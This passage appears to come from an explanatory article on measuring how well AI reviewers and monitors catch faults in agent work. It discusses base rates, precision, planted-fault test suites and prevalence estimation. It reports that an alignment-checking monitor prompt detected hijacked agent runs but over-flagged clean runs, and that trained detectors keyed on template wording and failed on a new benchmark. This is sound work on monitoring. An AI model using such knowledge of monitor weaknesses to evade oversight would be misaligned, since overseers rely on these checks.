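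The same could happen with fabricated results. A journal with many fabrications may also receive many careless but honest papers, while the few fabrications at a stricter journal may be subtle. Murad and colleagues excluded studies that had recruited sick and healthy people separately, which are the medical equivalent of planted-fault suites. Their results show that two real settings with different fault rates are likely to differ in other ways too, but because of this exclusion they don't show that changing the number of clean controls would change a reviewer's rates.

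Rates for AI reviewers can change even more between sets of items. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that asks a model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. Running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 87% of the hijacked runs in one benchmark and 88% in another. But it flagged 31% of the clean runs in the first and 3.8% in the second. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 5% at the first benchmark's rates and 32% at the second's. The first benchmark's hard clean runs may explain part of the difference.

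None of the detectors trained on the first benchmark ranked hijacked runs above clean ones more reliably than chance on the second (AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52). The detector that used the full text had scored 0.999 on the first benchmark. It had relied largely on differences in wording, because the generator used a different template for each kind of run.

### Checking the projection against real work

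A team can test the projection once the reviewer is in use. If Agent X flags 80 of 1,000 real analyses and the estimated fault rate of 4% is right, 32 of those flags should be correct. If experts check all 80 and confirm only ten, the false-alarm rate is probably higher in real work than in the suite.

Missed faults are harder to check. The projection implies that eight of the 920 analyses Agent X cleared are faulty, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one. Confirming a catch rate this way would mean checking nearly all the cleared work, so planted faults remain useful even when they don't perfectly resemble real ones.

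A team that only wants to estimate how common faults are can do so without the suite's rates. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++, in which experts check a random sample of the real work and the reviewer's flags are used only to refine the experts' result. Suppose experts find faults in 5% of a sample, and the reviewer flagged 9% of that sample but 8% of all the work. The sample was probably slightly worse than average, so the method lowers the estimate by a fraction of that one-point gap. If the fraction is one half, the estimate becomes 4.5%. The method chooses the fraction that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a reviewer whose flags are only weakly related to the faults has little influence. In Fiedler's simulations, the method remained reliable at values of J where the Rogan-Gladen correction did not.
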